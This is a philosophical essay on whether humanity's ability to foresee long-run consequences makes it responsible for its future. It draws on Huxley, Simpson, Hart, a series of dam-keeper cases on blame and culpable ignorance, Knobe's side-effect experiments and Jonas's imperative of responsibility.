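# Whether Foresight Makes Humanity Responsible for Its Own Future

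## The claim that a species able to foresee must steer

Whether humanity is responsible for its own future is a fairly new question in moral philosophy. Natural selection works without a plan, and for most of the history of life no organism could be held responsible for where its lineage was heading, because none could foresee it. Even in human civilisations, people planned harvests, wars and dynasties, but hardly anyone chose a course of action because of its effects on the world several centuries later. Many writers think this changed once humans understood enough about nature and themselves to foresee some of the long-run results of their actions. These writers hold that being able to foresee where it is going gives our species a duty to steer.

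Julian Huxley and George Gaylord Simpson, biologists who helped build modern Darwinism, each made this claim in the years after the Second World War.

### Huxley's managing director

Huxley (1887–1975) was a British evolutionary biologist and the first Director-General of UNESCO. In his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, he wrote that it is as if man had suddenly been made "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution". Nobody asked man whether he wanted the post or prepared him for it, and "he can't refuse the job". Whether or not people know what they are doing, they are "in point of fact determining the future direction of evolution". The job is to realise human possibilities as fully as possible. For Huxley, that included better towns, better education, techniques of spiritual development and a policy to restrain population growth, since "quality of people, not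 mere quantity" should be the aim. Huxley was a eugenicist, and the phrase is a reminder that people who agree that someone must steer may have alarming ideas about the direction.

Huxley had been working towards the essay for years. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) traces his use of the word "transhumanism" to a private note of February 1951, in which he proposed it as a name for "the religion of the future". It also sets out the biological reasoning behind his managing director metaphor. Huxley believed that natural selection had reached physiological limits in most lines of descent and would bring no more large-scale progress, so the next large change would have to come from humans. In 1950 he held that the evolution of man was the one great advance of the last ten million years or so. Few biologists would now accept that reasoning or the idea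 of progress it relies on, but the causal claim that humans shape evolution doesn't depend on either. Humans change the climate, drive species extinct and edit genomes, all of which alters the course of evolution whether or not selection has stalled.

Simpson, an American palaeontologist, had given a plainer version eight years earlier in *The Meaning of Evolution* (1949), in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *George Gaylord Simpson Quotes*. Man can choose to develop his capacities and try to rise further, Simpson writes, or he can choose otherwise, and "the choice is his responsibility, and his alone". He argues that no automatic process will raise man, and that man must supply a purpose because evolution has none.

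Simpson seems to argue by elimination that we are in charge because nothing else is. But the absence of anyone in charge does not put anyone in particular in charge. If a beach has no lifeguard, the nearest sunbather does not acquire a lifeguard's duties. If she can swim and sees a child in trouble, most people would say she ought to do something, but her duty comes from seeing the child and being able to help. Simpson needs a similar step from awareness and ability to duty, which the passage does not contain.

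*Evolutionary Ethics in the Twentieth Century* (Maienschein and Ruse, 1999) begins with a historian's remark that Julian Huxley was the Herbert Spencer of twentieth-century Darwinism and Simpson, in some ways, its Thomas Henry Huxley. Spencer, a Victorian philosopher, drew moral guidance from the direction of evolution, while T. H. Huxley, Julian's grandfather, thought that ethics had to resist what evolution favours. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore charged Spencer with the "naturalistic fallacy", the mistake of treating "good" as if it meant some natural property, such as being more highly evolved. The charge has some force against Julian Huxley, who bases his account of what humanity should do on evolution's tendency to realise new possibilities. It has much less force against the bare claim that humans are responsible for their future, because that claim is compatible with any view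 about which futures are good. The bare claim still needs an explicitly moral premise, since biology alone cannot establish a duty.

### What human foresight is

The psychologists Suddendorf and Corballis, in *The evolution of foresight* (2007), give the most useful account of the ability this claim relies on. They call it mental time travel, which means reliving past events in the mind and "pre-living" future ones, and they place it at the top of a scale of flexibility. At the bottom, a hibernating animal hoards food for a winter it has never experienced, because selection has built in the habit. A conditioned animal can learn that a sound signals food, but it responds only when it hears the sound. General knowledge makes behavior less dependent on the present, so someone who knows that winters are cold can prepare in July. Mental time travel also lets people prepare for a particular event.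 Someone with a job interview next week can imagine the questions and try out replies.

Suddendorf and Corballis argue that remembering and imagining rely on much the same mental processes. Amnesic patients who cannot answer simple questions about yesterday are equally unable to say what might happen tomorrow, and children can answer both kinds of question only from about the age of four. The definition of foresight does not require accuracy, so imagining an interview in advance counts even if the interview goes quite differently.

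In 2007 Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis found "no convincing evidence" of foresight in other animals. Under their test, the behaviour must be voluntary and solve a problem that is not yet present, and the experimenter must rule out luck, instinct, conditioning and general knowledge. Others have since tried to meet that test. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens would select and keep a tool that opened a baited box many hours later. Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf replied that the birds' training had already paired the tool with food, so a learned preference might explain the choice. *The human mind is a virtual time machine* (Bhattacharya, 2023) still introduced an interview with Suddendorf by stating that thinking about the future makes humans unique.

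The evidence about ravens matters little to the question of responsibility. A bird that provides for tomorrow morning is not choosing among futures for its species, and if some animal turned out to be capable of mental time travel, that would not reduce humans' ability to foresee.

The gap between foreseeing an interview and foreseeing a century is more troublesome. Suddendorf and Corballis observe that people can imagine events after their own deaths, but nobody pre-lives the year 2300 the way they pre-live a dinner party. Foresight about so distant a time relies on general knowledge that earlier people recorded and later people corrected. Both biologists saw this. Huxley listed "accumulating and pooling conscious experience" among the things that make humans new, and Simpson called the inheritance of learning "a new sort of heredity". So the psychological evidence establishes that individuals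 can let imagined futures guide what they do, but not that anyone can foresee the course of a civilisation, which depends on the quality of the pooled knowledge.

*Foresight* is the ability to represent possible outcomes of one's options and let them guide what one does. *Steering* is choosing among courses of action because of where each would take civilisation in the long run. Huxley's managing director might determine the direction of evolution for ten thousand years without steering, if he never considered those long-run effects when making his choices. *Chance* is whatever no one controls, whether or not it is random or predictable. An asteroid on a perfectly known orbit is a matter of chance until someone is able to deflect it.

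The definition of chance also covers a good deal that people bring about. The population growth that worried Huxley was the sum of a very large number of private decisions, and no one had decided on the sum. So long as no one could control it, the total was chance in this sense, though every birth in it had human causes. (The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the line between chance and choice central to his account of morality.)

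### Cause, role, capacity, liability

The word "responsible" has several meanings that are easy to confuse, which makes the claim about humanity's future sound more secure than it is. The standard way of separating them comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who illustrated them in a 1967 essay with the story of a drunken sea captain.

The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, which is responsibility as a *role* because the duty came with his post. He drank throughout the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is responsibility as *cause*. He said the winter storms were responsible, and this is also a claim about cause, since a storm can cause a wreck even though it can't hold a post or deserve blame. Some people thought he was mad, but doctors judged him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the *capacity* to understand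 and control them. Finally, the courts found him responsible in the sense of *liability*, meaning that he had to face punishment and pay for the damage. Hart recognised a moral counterpart, in which the person is liable to blame.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg was also working out the meaning of the word "responsibility" when Hart was. *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, by the legal philosopher John Gardner, discusses Hart's essay alongside Feinberg's papers from the same period. One of those papers, "Responsibility for the Future", was not published until 1988.

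Greenberg's *What Does It Say About Me* explains that Hart grounds responsibility for negligence in a person's "cognitive and volitional capacities" to do what the law requires. These correspond closely to foresight and control. But in Hart's story, having both capacities only makes a person eligible for responsibility. It does not make them responsible for whatever they can foresee and control. Every sane and sober adult on board could understand that the ship was in danger, and some could perhaps have taken the wheel, but only the captain had the job of keeping the ship safe.

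The meanings also differ in whether they concern the past or the future. *Backward-looking responsibility* is being open to blame or praise for something that has happened. *Forward-looking responsibility* is having a duty to ensure that something does or does not happen. The captain had forward-looking responsibility before the ship sailed, and backward-looking responsibility after the wreck because he had failed in his duty. One can exist without the other. The coastguard officer who takes charge of the rescue has a duty towards the survivors but bears no blame for their being in the water. Philosophers of technology use the forward-looking sense when they discuss inventions whose effects are still to come. Waelbers (2011), in *Tools for a Forward-Looking Responsibility*, asks what would help practitioners to exercise this responsibility for the future social roles of technologies.

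Huxley moves from causal responsibility to the responsibility of a role, and then to forward-looking responsibility, without arguing for either step. His claim that humans are "in point of fact determining" the direction of evolution is about cause. It also makes "he can't refuse the job" sound right, since nobody can avoid having effects. But a managing director holds a role, and Huxley soon writes of a "cosmic office" for which the species must prepare itself. By the end he is writing of "our cosmic duty", a full forward-looking responsibility that includes promoting the welfare of generations to come.

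Huxley needs a further premise, because causing something does not by itself create a duty. More than two billion years ago cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, began to fill the air with oxygen. They changed the direction of evolution at least as much as humans have so far, and no one thinks they were responsible for steering it. When Huxley adds that man determines the future "whether he is conscious of what he is doing or not", he describes a role that the microbes had too. Humans differ in having foresight, which Huxley recognizes in his opening lines when he writes that the universe has become able to understand something of its past and its possible future. His case for human responsibility should rest on that foresight, but he leaves it out at the point where the argument needs it.

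Huxley's talk of "destiny" adds to the confusion, because no one can have a duty about an inescapable outcome. Simpson is clearer and says outright that man can choose otherwise. The two can be reconciled if humans cannot escape having the choice but are free in how they make it. In fairness to Huxley, he was writing a short manifesto and qualified his image with "as if".

### The argument

The missing steps can be supplied. Put as an argument, the claim has four premises.

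1. Humans can foresee, well enough to guide action, how some choices would affect the long-run course of civilisation.
2. Which course civilisation takes depends on those choices.
3. Whoever can foresee and control an outcome that matters morally is responsible for it, even when they only let it happen.
4. Humanity, or some part of it, is an agent that can bear this responsibility.

So humanity is responsible for its future.

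The responsibility in the conclusion is primarily forward-looking, a duty to make sure the future goes well or at least does not go terribly. Those who had this duty are to blame afterwards if they neglected it without an excuse.

The premise about foresight is only that, for some choices, people can tell enough about the long run to have a reason to prefer one option. They need not foresee everything that will follow. Simpson could have accepted this premise, although he suspected that the human species was not intelligent enough to say fully what life, or man, is.

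Foresight does not guarantee control, since someone can foresee an event perfectly and be unable to change it, like an astronomer who watches a star collapse. Huxley himself had doubts about human control. In the preface to *New Bottles for New Wine*, the 1957 book in which his essay first appeared, he wrote that the Nazi extermination camps and the Communist purges had taught people that their control extended "only to external nature", and that the conquest of human nature was still to come. A species that can dam rivers but cannot govern itself may greatly affect its future while having little control over it.

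The third premise, the *bridge principle*, is the argument's central moral claim. It replaces Huxley's appointment with ability, so no one has to give humanity the job. Hans Jonas, the German-born philosopher who wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility*, held a similar view. Without the final clause, about letting things happen, humanity could escape responsibility for the future by declining to steer, much as the sunbather could by staying on her towel. A critic is most likely to attack this clause, since on Hart's ship ability without a post did not seem to be enough.

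General scepticism about free will would defeat the argument, but only because it would remove blame for everything, including crimes such as burglary. It therefore gives no special reason to doubt that people are responsible for the long-run future if they are responsible for anything.

The argument needs its fourth premise because the bridge principle applies to agents who have both foresight and control, while the premises about foresight and control are only about humans in general. Those premises could both be true even if no single agent had both. The people who understand where emissions lead may have no power over them, while the power is spread among ministers, companies and motorists who have not considered the consequences. Huxley himself located the new awareness "in a few of us human beings" but gave the directorship to the entire species. Simpson, in the 1967 edition of *The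 Meaning of Evolution*, instead made scientists "individually responsible" for seeing that the knowledge they acquire is finally used for good. Individual scientists can bear a duty, but they may not control what others do with their results. If the only agents who have both foresight and control are parts of humanity, the conclusion holds for those parts, not for humanity as a whole.

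## What foresight does to one person's responsibility

According to the bridge principle, people are responsible for whatever they can both foresee and control. Philosophers have long studied these two abilities, nearly always in cases where one person does one thing. Such cases leave out most of what makes a whole species' responsibility difficult to judge, so they are useful for isolating what foresight contributes.

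### The keeper of a dam

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, holds that people earn praise and blame for what they do voluntarily, and pardon or sometimes pity for what they do involuntarily. An act can be involuntary because of compulsion, meaning that its cause lies outside the person and he contributes nothing, as when a wind carries him off. It can also be involuntary because of ignorance, as in Aristotle's examples of a man who lets off a catapult when he only wants to show how it works, and someone who gives a man a drink to save him but kills him. To act voluntarily, a person must be the source of the act and know the circumstances.

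Aristotle holds that having only bad options does not make an act compelled, since a person may still control what they do. Sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm would not do so in good weather, but he counts the act as closer to voluntary than involuntary because they could have kept the goods.

Modern philosophers have kept both parts of this account. The *control condition* requires that what happened depended in the right way on the person's choice. The *epistemic condition* requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might follow. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists four things a person might need to be aware of: what they are doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and their alternatives. Foresight is mainly awareness of consequences, but a person who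 compares the outcomes of different options must also be aware of having alternatives.

This awareness need not amount to knowledge. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man called Dorfman who buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, and puts it in his wife's tea. It really is arsenic, and she dies. Dorfman had no good grounds for believing the chemist, so he did not know that he was poisoning her, but he is no less to blame. Philosophers tend to analyse foresight of consequences as true belief, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*. On that analysis, someone who acts on a badly founded forecast that turns out to be right cannot plead that he did not know.

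Some philosophers treat the epistemic condition as part of the control condition, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. This is understandable, since a child who presses buttons in a cockpit is not controlling the plane in any useful sense. But keeping the conditions separate lets us vary one while holding the other fixed.

Suppose a man looks after a dam above a valley. He opens a gate to lower the reservoir so he can inspect the wall, and the water floods a village and kills fifty people. We can vary what he foresees while keeping the rest of the case the same, so that he always has full control of the gate and nobody forces him to open it.

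- The *certain keeper* knows that the village will flood.
- The *gambling keeper* thinks there is a 10% chance that it will, and he is right about the odds.
- The *careless keeper* has no idea, but a gauge in his hut shows that the river is dangerously high, and he does not look at it.
- The *unlucky keeper* has no idea either. He checks the gauge, but an hour earlier a landslip turned the river towards the village, and nothing he could have consulted would have told him.

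Aristotle would blame the keeper who was certain and pardon the unlucky one, if the unlucky one is sorry afterwards. He reserves the label "not voluntary" for someone who acts from ignorance and feels no regret. He would also blame the careless keeper. In a later chapter, included in *The Complete Aristotle*, he observes that the law punishes a man for his ignorance itself if he is responsible for it. Drunken offenders faced double penalties because they could have stayed sober, and the law treated ignorance through carelessness the same way. Philosophers now use the term *culpable ignorance* for not knowing something through one's own fault.

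The gambling keeper is harder to classify, because people in Aristotle's examples either know a fact or don't, such as whether a spear has a button on its point. The keeper knows that opening the gate carries a 10% chance of killing fifty people. That is five deaths in expectation, which is a lot to risk for a look at a wall. If he opened it once a month, and each opening carried the same independent risk, he would have about a 72% chance of flooding the village within a year (1 − 0.9¹²), and it would be strange to call that flood an accident.

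Philosophers also disagree about how exact foresight has to be. Suppose a keeper expected the water to sweep cars off the road below the dam and never thought of the village. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas have argued that a person is to blame for a result only if he believed a result of just that kind could follow. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think a more general belief is enough, such as that someone would be harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers usually require only that the result was reasonably foreseeable. The looser standards seem right, since otherwise people could avoid blame by keeping their predictions vague.

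### Foreseen but unwanted harm

The certain keeper might protest that he never wanted to drown anyone. He wanted to look at a wall, and he would have been glad if the villagers had all been away that day.

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick proposes that, for moral purposes, we count as intended every consequence that a person foresees "as certain or probable". He argues that nobody can escape responsibility for a bad consequence he foresaw by pleading that he did not desire it. On this view, the keeper intended the flood, because he chose to empty the reservoir knowing that a flood would follow.

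Sidgwick's wording does not quite cover the gambling keeper, since a flood with a 10% chance is not probable. The natural fix is to say that the gambler foresaw with certainty that he would expose fifty people to a one-in-ten risk of drowning, and so he chose to expose them. He makes the same choice in the nine cases out of ten when the village stays dry. The careless and unlucky keepers foresaw no flood, so on Sidgwick's definition they did not intend one. The careless keeper is still at fault, but for something other than what he intended.

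Catholic moralists developed a rival approach, the *doctrine of double effect*, out of Thomas Aquinas's defence of killing in self-defence. They hold that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives four conditions from the New Catholic Encyclopedia, which in plainer words are these:

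1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person does not will the bad effect, though he may permit it, and he avoids it if he can get the good effect without it.
3. The good effect comes directly from the act and not by way of the bad effect.
4. The good effect is good enough to make up for allowing the bad one.

Michael Walzer argues that the person must also accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to keep the harm as small as possible.

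None of this helps a keeper who floods a village to inspect a wall, because an inspection is not nearly a good enough reason. The gambling keeper has a slightly better case, since Catholic writers consider how likely a harm is when they weigh it, but a routine inspection can wait until the river drops. The careless and unlucky keepers cannot appeal to the doctrine, because it covers only foreseen harms.

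The doctrine of double effect matters when the keeper has a better reason to open the gate. Suppose the wall is about to give way, and the whole reservoir will then drown a town of five thousand. The keeper sounds the siren, waits as long as he dares and opens the gate, flooding the village. Lowering the water saves the town, and would have saved it even if the village had been empty, so the villagers' deaths are not his means of saving it. Now suppose a general opens the same gate to drown the same fifty villagers, hoping to terrify the enemy into surrender, and this saves five thousand lives. Defenders of double effect hold that the keeper may open the gate and the general may not, and many people feel the same. Both men intended the deaths by Sidgwick's definition, because both foresaw them.

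The two views disagree less than they seem to, because double effect is a doctrine about what people may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that calling deaths a side effect does not show that the person who caused them was not responsible for them. The keeper has to answer for the fifty villagers, though the emergency justifies what he did. Sidgwick would also require a justification from him. Almost no one burns coal in order to warm the climate, so if humanity had to answer for its effects on the future, it would usually plead that it foresaw them but did not aim at them. On both views, humanity would then be admitting responsibility and offering at most the start of a justification.

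Under double effect, it can be unclear what counts as a side effect. The keeper intends to send water down the valley, where the village is. Flooding the village could be a further result of what he intends, or just what he intends under another description. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and no solution is generally accepted.

T. M. Scanlon and others have raised a more damaging objection, that a person's intentions do not seem to settle what he may do. Suppose the keeper in the emergency hates the villagers and opens the gate gladly because he wants them dead. The doctrine forbids this because he intends the bad effect. He would therefore have to leave the gate shut and let five thousand people drown because of his state of mind, which cannot be right. His hatred shows a good deal about him and how he reasons, but a keeper should open the gate whatever his motives.

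Sidgwick had made nearly the same point about motives. He wrote that if an act is clearly a duty that nobody else can perform as properly, it would be absurd to omit it because of a bad motive. A defender of double effect could reply that the hateful keeper should open the gate with a better intention. But the keeper may be unable to form one in time to save the town. The distinction between intending and foreseeing is more reliable for judging people than for deciding what they may do.

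### When ignorance is no excuse

Nearly everyone thinks the careless keeper's ignorance does not excuse him, because he should have looked at the gauge. It is surprisingly difficult to explain why his failure to look defeats an excuse that at first seems valid.

Holly Smith's 1983 paper "Culpable Ignorance" gave the modern debate its vocabulary. She called an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant that her later conduct is wrong a *benighting act*. Ignoring the gauge is one, and so is throwing away an unread bulletin about the river. Philosophers disagree about whether blame for such an act carries over to what the person later does in ignorance. Suppose two keepers throw away the same bulletin in January. In June one of them opens the gate and floods the village, while the other happens to be on holiday. If blame attaches only to what they did in January, they are equally to blame,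 even though one of them caused fifty deaths. Most philosophers think that the fault does carry over, at least in part, but Smith doubts it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, Zimmerman goes further and holds that even foreseen consequences add nothing to the blame a person earns by deciding to do wrong.

Zimmerman in 1997 and Rosen in 2004 used culpable ignorance to argue for scepticism about blame, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument in detail. In June the keeper does not know that opening the gate is dangerous, so he is to blame for the flood only if he is to blame for not knowing. People cannot choose their beliefs at will, so he can be to blame for his ignorance only because of something he did, such as throwing the bulletin away. He is to blame for that only if he knew at the time that he ought to read it. If he thought it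 was another circular about parking, he was ignorant in January as well, and any blame must go back to a still earlier act. The blame can originate only in something he did while consciously believing that it was wrong, all things considered. Philosophers call acting against one's own judgement *akrasia*, and Rosen concludes that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act".

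Zimmerman suspects that ignorant wrongdoing very rarely has such an origin, and Rosen thinks it may be impossible to find out whether it does. If they are right, much everyday blame is unjustified. They extend the argument to moral ignorance, so a keeper whose upbringing taught him that villagers do not count, and who has never knowingly refused to question it, would have an excuse even if he foresaw every death. Aristotle, by contrast, thought that ignorance of the circumstances could excuse someone, but that people deserve blame for not knowing what they ought to do.

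The result is hard to accept because it means that a keeper who walks past the gauge, feels a pang of conscience and keeps walking is to blame for the flood, but a keeper who has never thought about the villagers is not. Critics have therefore looked for the mistaken step in the argument.

Rik Peels and others deny that a person must consciously believe he is doing wrong to be blameworthy. People hold most of their beliefs without having them in mind, and they can still act on those beliefs or in spite of them. If only conscious beliefs counted, anyone could avoid blame by deliberately not thinking about what they were doing. Alexander Guerrero argues that a person can be blameworthy even if he is only unsure whether he is doing wrong, because someone who may be about to do serious harm ought to hold back.

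William FitzPatrick traces culpable ignorance to intellectual vices such as arrogance, laziness and incuriosity. His example is Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who sincerely believes that his methods are permissible. FitzPatrick argues that Potter could reasonably have been more critical of himself, given his abilities and opportunities, and that his vices prevented it. Neil Levy replies that Potter does not see his vices as vices, so by his own standards he has no reason to question himself, and it is not reasonable to expect him to.

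Matthew Talbert and Elizabeth Harman think blame depends on *quality of will*, the regard or disregard for other people that an action expresses. A slaveholder who beats a slave shows contempt for him whatever the slaveholder believes about slavery. On this view moral ignorance is a weak excuse, though most people who hold it blame a person only if he knew the facts of what he was doing.

George Sher departs furthest from the sceptics in *Who Knew?* (2009). In his best-known case, Alessandra drives to school on a hot day to collect her children and leaves the dog in the van, as usual, for what should be a few minutes. A dispute at the school takes hours to sort out, and she forgets the dog and returns to find it unconscious. Alessandra never chose to endanger the dog, bears it no ill will and did nothing earlier that was clearly wrong, yet she seems to be to blame. Sher argues that a person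 can meet the epistemic condition without being aware of the danger. She meets it if she should and could have been aware of the danger, given her evidence and abilities, and if her failure came from the attitudes and traits that make her the person she is. In Alessandra's case these traits are devotion to her children and anxiety about conflict, neither of which is a vice.

Since nobody controls what slips their mind, Sher drops the condition that people are responsible only for what they control, and asks whether the wrong originated in the person. Levy agrees that an act must originate in someone for her to be responsible for it, but denies that this is enough, because a lapse with causes in Alessandra's psychology may show nothing about how much she cares. Sher's claim that she "could have" remembered is also doubtful. It means that she would have remembered in an appropriate range of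 similar situations, but if most people under that much strain would have forgotten, it is unclear what the appropriate range is.

The accounts come apart when they are applied to the dam.

| | Zimmerman and Rosen | Quality of will | Sher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain keeper | To blame only if he consciously believed that opening the gate was wrong, all things considered | To blame, because he put an inspection above the villagers' lives | To blame, because he was aware of what he was doing |
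| Gambling keeper | To blame only if he consciously believed that taking the risk was wrong | To blame if taking the risk shows too little concern for the villagers | To blame, because he was aware of a risk that he should not have taken |
| Careless keeper | To blame only if his ignorance goes back to something he did in the belief that it was wrong | Usually not to blame, because he did not know the facts, though some would blame him if the lapse shows indifference | To blame if he should and could have known, and his own traits caused the lapse |
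| Unlucky keeper | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame |

Guerrero's reply seems the most useful one for the careless keeper. Anyone who runs a dam knows that water is dangerous and that gauges are there for a reason, so the keeper can know he is taking a risk without thinking he is doing wrong. Sher's account is needed only for pure lapses like Alessandra's.

Even if the regress argument succeeds, it removes only blame, which is backward-looking. It assumes that the keeper ought to have read the bulletin, and Rosen accepts that people have obligations to inform themselves. The keeper had that obligation even though he was unaware of it. He might therefore be blameless for the flood and still have failed in a forward-looking duty to find out what the gate would do.

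### How people judge

Philosophers test their accounts of blame against intuitions about cases, and experimenters have checked what other people's intuitions are.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, randomly assigned 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In the first, the vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The second story is the same, except that the chairman is told the programme will help the environment, and it does. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the other group said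 he had helped it intentionally.

Knobe then tried a military story on 42 other people. A lieutenant orders a squad up a hill, knowing in one version that the move will put the men in the line of fire and in the other that it will take them out of it. In both versions he doesn't care about the effect on the men. In the first, 77% said he exposed the men intentionally, and in the second, 30% said he rescued them intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise. The versions of the chairman story were not perfectly matched (the harm comes after a "but" and the help after an "and"), but later studies have found the same asymmetry many times.

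Ordinary usage is therefore close to Sidgwick's for bad effects but far from it for good ones. This is awkward for double effect, because if people call a bad effect intentional partly because they already disapprove of it, they cannot safely give "he intended it" as their reason for disapproving. But Knobe's results show little about how much foresight adds to blame, because the chairman and the lieutenant always know exactly what will happen. People may have been reacting mainly to the characters' indifference.

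Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, gave people stories about events that ended badly and asked them to rate how far key events had caused the outcome and how much blame they deserved. People gave more blame when an action was intentional and when the outcome was more foreseeable. Their ratings of cause followed the same pattern, which is surprising because foreseeability should make no difference to what someone caused. The careless keeper and the unlucky keeper let out the same water through the same gate. Ordinary people seem to move from blame to cause, the reverse of Huxley's move from cause to duty, which he made without an argument. Xiao and colleagues have repeated Lagnado and Channon's second experiment under a preregistered plan and released all their data, though their abstract gives no results.

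Cushman (2008) found that people judge whether an act was wrong mainly by what the person believed and wanted. When they decide how much blame or punishment he deserves, they also consider whether he caused harm. So they would probably call the gambling keeper's decision equally wrong whether or not the village flooded, but blame him more if it did. Cushman also found that people are more lenient towards someone who tries and fails to do harm if the harm then happens anyway from an independent cause. A keeper who tried to drown the village but found the gate jammed would probably get less blame if a cloudburst flooded the village that night than if no flood came.

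Ordinary opinion therefore conflicts with Zimmerman's view on whether outcomes add to blame. This would not trouble him much, because he thinks a sound theory of responsibility may show that many ordinary judgements are mistaken.

### What foresight adds

The certain keeper and the unlucky keeper had the same job, opened the same gate and did the same damage. Only the unlucky keeper can truthfully say that he did not know and could not have known. Foresight affects a person's responsibility by removing that excuse.

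Foresight does not give anyone control, any more than it gives an astronomer control of a collapsing star. An engineer in a distant city may see on her screen that a dam keeper is about to flood a village, but if she has no switch and the line to the dam is dead, she is not to blame for the flood. Aristotle remarks that people deliberate about what they can bring about by their own efforts, and that no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians. Even complete knowledge of Scythia would not give a Spartan the power to choose its constitution.

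Foresight also does not create the duty that the certain keeper breaks. Suppose that lowering the reservoir will flood nobody but will leave a strip of mud in front of a lakeside hotel. Guests will leave and the owner will lose money. The keeper foresees and controls this loss as fully as the certain keeper foresees and controls the flood. But he does nothing wrong, because he has no duty to preserve the hotel's view. His duty to spare the villagers' lives existed before he made any forecast.

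Foresight can still change what a duty requires. Once the keeper learns that the river is high, his duty not to drown people requires him to leave the gate shut. If the engineer's phone line to the dam were working, most people would expect her to call. But she would then have a duty to stop a flood she did not cause, and her ability to predict the flood and call the dam does not explain where that duty comes from.

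## Whether power over the future creates a duty to use it

The bridge principle is supposed to explain both why the engineer ought to call the dam keeper and why a species with some power over its future ought to use that power.

### Can and ought

Philosophers usually credit Kant with the principle that *ought implies can*, which means that if someone ought to do something, she is able to do it. People mostly use it to excuse themselves. For example, a man who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, though he may have a duty to shout for somebody who can.

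Not everyone accepts that a duty requires the power to fulfil it. In 1984 Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagined a man who promises at noon to meet a friend at six, but at five goes to a film too far away for him to get back in time. At half past five he can no longer keep the appointment, but it would be odd to say that he no longer ought to.

The converse, that whoever can do something ought to do it, is much harder to defend because it conflicts with "ought implies can" whenever someone has a real choice. Suppose someone can either open a gate or leave it shut. If "can" implied "ought", she would have a duty to do each. On the usual assumption that duties to do two things add up to a duty to do both, she would then have a duty to do something impossible, which "ought implies can" rules out.

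The bridge principle is much narrower than this, since it covers only outcomes that matter morally, but it is still too broad. A healthy adult can give a kidney to a stranger and can foresee that the stranger will die without one. Most people would admire her for donating but would not blame her if she didn't. A surgeon may foresee that five patients will die unless he takes the organs of a sixth, but he has a duty not to save them that way. So the principle needs a condition about the burden an act places on the person who does it, and another about what the act does to other people. It probably also needs some account of why the duty falls on a particular person, because thousands of people have a suitable kidney.

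### Jonas's argument

Hans Jonas has a longer argument for responsibility than the slogan "we must because we can" suggests. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, uses the slogan to sum up Jonas's claim in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984) that with responsibility "the mere capacity is the sufficient condition for the actuality". In that claim, Jonas seems at first to accept the failed inference from power to duty.

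Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, a lecture that outlines much of his later book, begins his historical argument with the chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at how clever man is. Man ploughs the earth and nets the fish, but the earth is ageless and the sea inexhaustible, so nobody has to look after them. Jonas argues that morality therefore concerned life inside the city, among people who were alive at the same time. "Love thy neighbor" and Kant's rule against treating people merely as means both assume that the person acting and the person affected share a present. No one blamed a person for the remote, unintended results of a well-considered act.

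Jonas argues that modern technology has extended human responsibility to the entire biosphere "because of our power over it". The technology's effects spread across the planet, accumulate and often cannot be undone, so each generation acts in circumstances that earlier ones have altered.

That "because" is the bridge principle, and the 1979 book tries to justify it. Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, reconstructs the reasoning in detail. In outline it goes like this:

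1. Living things have purposes of their own. Even the simplest organism works to keep itself alive.
2. The capacity to have purposes is good in itself, whatever the particular purposes are.
3. Whatever is good in itself ought to exist.
4. When such a thing comes within the power of someone who can recognise its claim to exist, that person ought to take care of it.
5. Humans have this capacity in its highest form, and technology has given them power over whether humanity continues.

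So humans ought to make sure that humanity continues.

Jonas admits that he cannot strictly prove the second step. He argues that anyone who rejects it must recommend freedom from purpose, as the doctrine of nirvana does, and so adopts that freedom as a purpose. But a person can deny that purposes are good in themselves without recommending anything.

The fourth step matters most here. Jonas distinguishes what ought to *be* from what someone ought to *do*. He thinks the universe ought to exist, but since nobody can affect whether it does, nobody has a duty about it. Tiarsmith gives the example of a comet. If a comet that nobody could have foreseen wiped out humanity, it would be a tragedy, but nobody would be to blame. If astronomers calculated that a comet would hit the earth in a hundred years, people would have to try to do something about it. For Jonas, then, something can have a claim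 to exist before anyone has the power to meet that claim, and the power makes meeting it somebody's duty.

In a late book Jonas adds that the thing must be vulnerable, a condition that *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) sets out alongside the condition about power. His model case is a newborn baby, which meets both conditions. It will die unless someone looks after it, and it has nothing to offer in return. Jonas writes that its "mere breathing uncontradictably addresses an ought to the world around". He thinks anyone who looks at the baby will see this without needing a theory. Future people also depend on others who get nothing back from them.

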